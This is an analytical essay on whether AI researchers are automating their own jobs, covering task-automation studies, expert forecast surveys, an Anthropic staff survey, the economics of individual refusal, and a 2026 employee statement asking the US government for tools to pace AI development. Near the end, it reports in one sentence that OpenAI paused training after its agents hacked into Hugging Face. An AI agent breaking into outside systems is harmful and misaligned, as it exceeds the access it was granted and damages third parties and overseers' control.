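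Both reasons concern how quickly developers can apply AI to a job, and would matter most if AI improved in sudden jumps in a few fields. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations, using over 60,000 judgements of AI's attempts by experienced workers. It found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, and much more of a "rising tide" of improvement across most tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to more than 70%.

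A rising tide would make AI researchers less special, because other office workers would be only slightly behind them. It would also weaken the protection in the ten-task example, where automating nine tasks makes the tenth valuable only if AI stays bad at it for a long time. If AI improves at all ten together, researchers would first spend their days checking mediocre work of every kind, and AI may automate the last task within a few years of the others. Mertens and colleagues calculate that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality.

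Work that is only just sufficient may not be good enough in research, where a mediocre idea can waste a month of computing. The study also draws its tasks from O\*NET, whose entries Epoch AI found too vague for AI research. Its results therefore apply more to the jobs that might be automated after AI research than to research itself.

People also disagree about which jobs inside a laboratory AI will replace first. The News International's *AI may replace researchers before engineers or sales* reports that Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI company Hyperbolic Labs, said an OpenAI researcher told him researchers would go first, infrastructure engineers later and sales staff last. Jin argues that much research follows predictable patterns of proposing, testing and analysing, which AI can do quickly and at scale. He says infrastructure work is harder to automate because it is chaotic and full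 of unusual cases, it relies on customised code that is not in models' training data, and mistakes are expensive.

Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected roughly the opposite. They considered engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas, because AI struggled with reasoning, novelty and reliability (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed a year later expected AI to improve first at coding and mathematics and eventually at AI development, gradually shifting from assistants to autonomous developers.

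Jin's claim is second-hand and its original source is anonymous, so it deserves little weight by itself. The evidence so far favours the interviewees. Claude traced a fault that had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which is the kind of messy infrastructure work that Jin thought would be safe. The agents of Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering but failed to satisfy the researchers. The two views overlap, though, because Jin also thinks that the best researchers, who redefine problems, will be hard to replace. He expects the routine work of running many experiments to be automated first, and in many laboratories engineers do that work.

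### When researchers expect to lose their own jobs

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do people's work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main questions: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when this will be true of every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

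| Survey taken | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent counts come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the latest survey round, whose results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives that round's forecasts.

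The gap between the last two columns is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, yet the respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years after that of all tasks. The task-based view can't explain the gap by saying that jobs include coordination that no list of tasks captures, because the definition covers every task, including coordination. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest that the wording may have led some people to think of physical work or of adoption when they answered about occupations.

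The surveys also asked about four occupations: truck driver, shop salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents in 2023 expected the first two to become fully automatable within roughly a decade and the other two later. According to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons moved later between 2016 and 2023, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, all four moved earlier.

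Respondents still tended to think their own kind of work would last. When the 2023 survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics. The sciences came next with 77, and healthcare had 56. Researchers know how hard their own work is, but people may also find it easier to imagine automating a job they have never done. More people skipped the question about AI researchers than any other in the survey, though about 90% of those who saw one version of it answered.

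Some of the respondents' forecasts about research already look too slow. In 2023 they thought AI would need about 12 years to replicate a good machine-learning paper without help, and 19 years to carry out and write up a study good enough for a leading conference. Less than three years later, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies could already do the engineering, though the rejected results suggest that the second forecast may prove more accurate than the first.

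The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For the question about all tasks, the first method implied a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. That 17-year difference is almost as large as the 19-year change in the forecast between 2016 and 2024.

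Portfolio reports that about 10% of the 19,874 addresses invited to the latest round produced a response, and that the people best placed to judge, staff at the leading companies, are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at these conferences. In 2023, people in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average. Their underrepresentation may push the forecast dates later, since the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading laboratories. Respondents to the latest round answered two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so none had yet worked with the agents that now write most of the company's code.

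## Why researchers keep doing it

Premise 5 is that engineers who improve AI act against their own interest. Many expect AI to take over their work eventually and keep improving it anyway. Whether that is self-defeating depends on what they would gain by holding back and what they care about besides the job. In two studies, people in the field described how they see their situation.

### What staff and researchers say

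In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. That gain is much smaller than the fourfold estimate of March 2026. About a quarter of what they did with Claude was work they would not have done otherwise. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

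Some engineers worried about losing their skills. Someone who tracks down a bug by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and learns how the system works along the way, but Claude often goes straight to the fault. Checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people lose when they stop writing code, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Some occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice. Another engineer said their skills were fading but they no longer needed them.

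Opinions about the future varied widely. One engineer felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to eventually make them and many others irrelevant. Others felt positive about the profession, and many said they could not predict what their work would look like in a few years. The first engineer's remark became the headline of an article by Shibu (2025), *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, but the study does not include a count of how many others felt the same way.

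Anthropic was studying its own staff's use of its own product, and the answers were not anonymous, since the first question in its *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. Respondents may therefore have exaggerated Claude's benefits, as Anthropic acknowledges, and may have been reluctant to tell their employer that they feared for their jobs. About half of them volunteered through internal channels, which probably favoured people with strong opinions. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common the fear is, but better evidence that some staff feel it, because a named employee had little reason to invent it.

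The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the same months worried more about AI's dangers to the world than about their own jobs. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews they worried that it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance, including a professor in China who said companies would no longer need so many researchers.

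The questions may have encouraged this emphasis, because the interviewers asked about "risks", a word that AI researchers tend to associate with disasters. The participants were also unusually interested in the topic. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. The interviewers found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

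Every participant from a leading AI company reported regular discussions about AI that improves itself, and said their employer encouraged them. Ignorance therefore does not explain why people carry on, at least inside the laboratories. Some participants also said that people who believe strongly in AI's potential are more likely to leave academia for a laboratory, which means that some laboratory staff had already decided the work was worth doing before they joined.

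Neither study reports why its participants stay in their jobs. At least four explanations are plausible, and they can all be true of the same person.

### They expect AI to make them more valuable

Engineers who expect AI to complement them rather than replace them have no reason to see automating their work as against their interests. Many of Anthropic's staff imagined themselves managing AI agents, and one expected to be accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". They gave Claude tasks that were dull or easy to check, and kept strategy and design for themselves.

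But staff were already handing over some of the work they said they usually kept. Code design and planning rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 10% in August, though part of the rise may come from changing habits rather than a better model. Researchers may also be too confident, since respondents to the AI Impacts survey often named their own kind of work as among the last that machines would take over.

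This explanation doesn't cover the engineer who expects to become irrelevant. She may still be right to stay, because she earns the most before AI replaces her. Suppose she earns $500,000 a year for five years until AI replaces her, then $100,000 a year for another 15. She makes $4 million in total. If she leaves now for a secure job at $150,000 a year, she makes $3 million over the same 20 years.

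### Pay and shares compensate them

Shares in her company can partly insure an engineer against losing her job to automation. Suppose losing it would cost her $3 million in future pay, and she owns shares worth $2 million. If automating research raises their value to $5 million, she breaks even. But if a rival automates research first, she could lose her job while her shares fall in value.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. An average doesn't show how unevenly a company distributes shares, and a recent recruit may own very few. If shares were the main reason people kept automating their own work, staff with few shares would probably object more than staff with many, but neither study compared the two groups.

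Pay also can't explain why people outside the laboratories do the same work. Entrants to the NanoGPT speedrun look for more efficient training methods without a laboratory salary, although success can lead to a laboratory job. Keller Jordan, who introduced the Muon optimiser in the speedrun, now works at OpenAI. Field and colleagues also interviewed doctoral students, whose pay is modest.

### They value the result more than the job

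Some researchers care more about what AI could do than about who builds it. An Anthropic engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point, but instead found that they had enjoyed the results of writing code, not the writing itself. An OpenAI employee who wants AI development to continue hopes that it will eliminate death and disease. If these people lose their jobs to an AI that does such things, they may still have got what they wanted, and premise 5 is false for them.

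But most people in Anthropic's study seem to care about the work as well. On average, 44% of what they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it, whereas someone who cared only about results would delegate whatever Claude did best, even if they enjoyed doing it. Another participant, a programmer for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era".

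Most participants in Field and colleagues' study thought that automating AI research was dangerous, so belief in AI's benefits cannot fully explain why researchers continue to do it.

### One person's refusal changes almost nothing

Suppose 1,000 engineers contribute equally, and five years of their work brings their replacement forward by one year. If one of them declines the work, she delays their replacement by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, which is worth $500 to her at a salary of $500,000 a year. But she gives up five years' salary, or $2.5 million, if she has no other job in the meantime.

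The delay depends on how important she is and on whether somebody replaces her.

| Assumption | Delay if she abstains |
|---|---|
| 1,000 equal engineers | about 9 hours |
| The same, but her laboratory hires someone 90% as good | about 53 minutes |
| She is one of 20 people who together account for half of the year | about 9 days |

The last row reflects Davidson's suggestion that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number in the double digits. Even then, the delay is worth only $12,500 to her.

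It is less obvious that the engineers are harming themselves as a group. When one abstains, she and the others each gain about $500, or about $500,000 in total, which is far less than the $2.5 million she gives up. If all 1,000 stopped work, each would lose five years' pay to postpone replacement by one year. Stopping would pay off only if their work brought replacement forward by more than five years. If they could all slow down and keep their salaries, each would gain an extra year's pay, but one engineer can't arrange that by resigning.

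This argument explains the engineer's choice better than it justifies it. If the same progress also causes a million people in other jobs to be replaced nine hours sooner, they lose about 1,000 years of employment in total. An engineer who cares about those people has a reason to hold back that isn't reflected in her own pay.

Of the four explanations, this one makes the fewest assumptions about what researchers believe or want. It shows why refusing achieves little, but not why anyone would choose this work over another well-paid job. The salary and the interest of the work are probably enough to explain that choice.

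### Where the comparison with companies fails

The engineer is in a similar position to the ten companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model. Each company saves $30 by automating a task and bears only $5 of the $50 in lost sales that results. A company that refuses to automate still loses sales when its rivals automate, just as an engineer who resigns still loses her profession almost as soon as she would have by staying.

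But the companies in the model and the engineers are harmed in different ways. The companies lose money because laid-off workers stop buying their products. The engineers suffer because AI does their work, and a laboratory that needs fewer of them loses almost no customers.

The model's treatment of competition therefore doesn't carry over to the engineers. In the model, merging every company into one would solve the problem, because a company with no competitors would not automate the task. A merger would not help the engineers, because a single laboratory that employed all 1,000 of them would keep the pay they lose.

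Profit sharing also works differently in AI laboratories than in the model. In the model, workers spend part of their share of a company's profits in the same market, which gives the company slightly more reason to hold back on automation. If companies had to give workers 20% of their profits and workers spent half of their income there, each company would bear about $5.50 of the $50 loss instead of $5, and would still gain about $24.50 by automating. No company would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only five cents in sales. AI laboratories do give staff shares because they compete for workers, which the model leaves out. Those shares probably make automation more likely, since they give engineers a reason to welcome it.

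Finally, the companies in the model are identical, so they all lose. Engineers differ from one another, and a senior researcher with valuable shares might gain from the same progress that ends a recent graduate's career.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model may describe the race between laboratories better than it describes the engineers' choices. In an extension of the model, AI also lets a company produce more, so each company automates further to take customers from its rivals, but none gains customers when they all do this. Similarly, each laboratory may speed up its research to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead if they all speed up.

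### "Pacing the Frontier"

Researchers who want to change the pace of AI development therefore have to act together. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of *Pacing the Frontier*'s list on the first day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Keller Jordan, who has made AI training more efficient, signed, and so did Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, one of the agents that now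 write much of the laboratories' code.

The signatories were still a small minority. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google and DeepMind's had signed. He points out that support was much higher among the best-known researchers.

The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They want the ability to brake if needed, as The Decoder puts it, but don't ask for a pause.

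The statement doesn't mention researchers' jobs, so it is not a protest against being replaced. But a slower pace would also postpone their replacement, and if the laboratories kept their staff, engineers would benefit, as in the example above. Some signatories also described the conflict in their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now says, "I kind of wish it was harder".

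Anthropic and OpenAI, the two laboratories with the most signatories, endorsed the statement. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to control the pace, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The employees were therefore making a request to the government rather than confronting their managers, several of whom had signed.

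Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, called the letter decent progress but thought it badly understated the danger. A reader of Zvi's article doubted that it would work, because employees' letters succeed by putting pressure on management, and this one was meant to change government policy. The reader compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public statements like this give officials cover to act.

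Some lawmakers wanted the laboratories to act without waiting for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They thought coordinated efforts to control the pace of AI progress were probably the only way to prevent one. Penington noted that such cooperation might conflict with competition law.

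### Would rivals simply continue?

The main objection to a slowdown is that competitors would carry on. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear slowing down would let China take the lead. Models that anyone can download are already closing the gap.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, companies can be better off agreeing not to automate a task even if some rivals refuse to join. If all ten companies automate, each loses $20. If seven agree not to, automation by the other three costs the market $150, or $15 per company. The seven then lose $15 each instead of $20, while the three rivals each gain $15. An agreement among only six achieves nothing, because each member still loses $20. By analogy, an agreement between the largest AI developers could help them even if a few others refused, but it would need enough members, and the outsiders would gain most.

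Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that companies could not enforce such an agreement privately, partly because they cannot see how much their rivals automate. The problem may be milder for AI laboratories. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would prefer to race even if it knew its rivals had stopped. But some signatories, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, call for everyone to slow down together, which suggests they would accept a slower pace if others did. If laboratories feel the same way, each mainly needs proof that the others have slowed down. A laboratory can also slow down alone for a while. Altman said OpenAI had paused model training after its agents hacked into Hugging Face.

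Proof would be hard to obtain, however. One researcher from a leading laboratory told Field and colleagues that checking compliance with limits on self-improving AI would be "a nightmare". Another participant pointed out that the more precisely a rule defines its limit, the further it gets from the danger people worry about. Inspectors might still be able to rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results, because research shared by MIRI and cited by Zvi found that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if the developer reports enough detail.

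Algorithmic efficiency makes the problem harder. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method is difficult to detect because it may be only a few lines of code. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would take less than eight months to offset a rule that halved each laboratory's training compute. The rule would also make engineers who find such improvements more valuable to their employers, so any agreement that limited only chips would strengthen the incentive to do the work that the technology paradox describes.

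Zvi warns that employees will probably lose their leverage over time. If agents could do 90% of a lab's research, a staff strike would slow that research much less than it would today. Researchers who want a say in the pace of AI development therefore have the most power while their employers still need them, but that is also when they have the least personal experience of being replaced.
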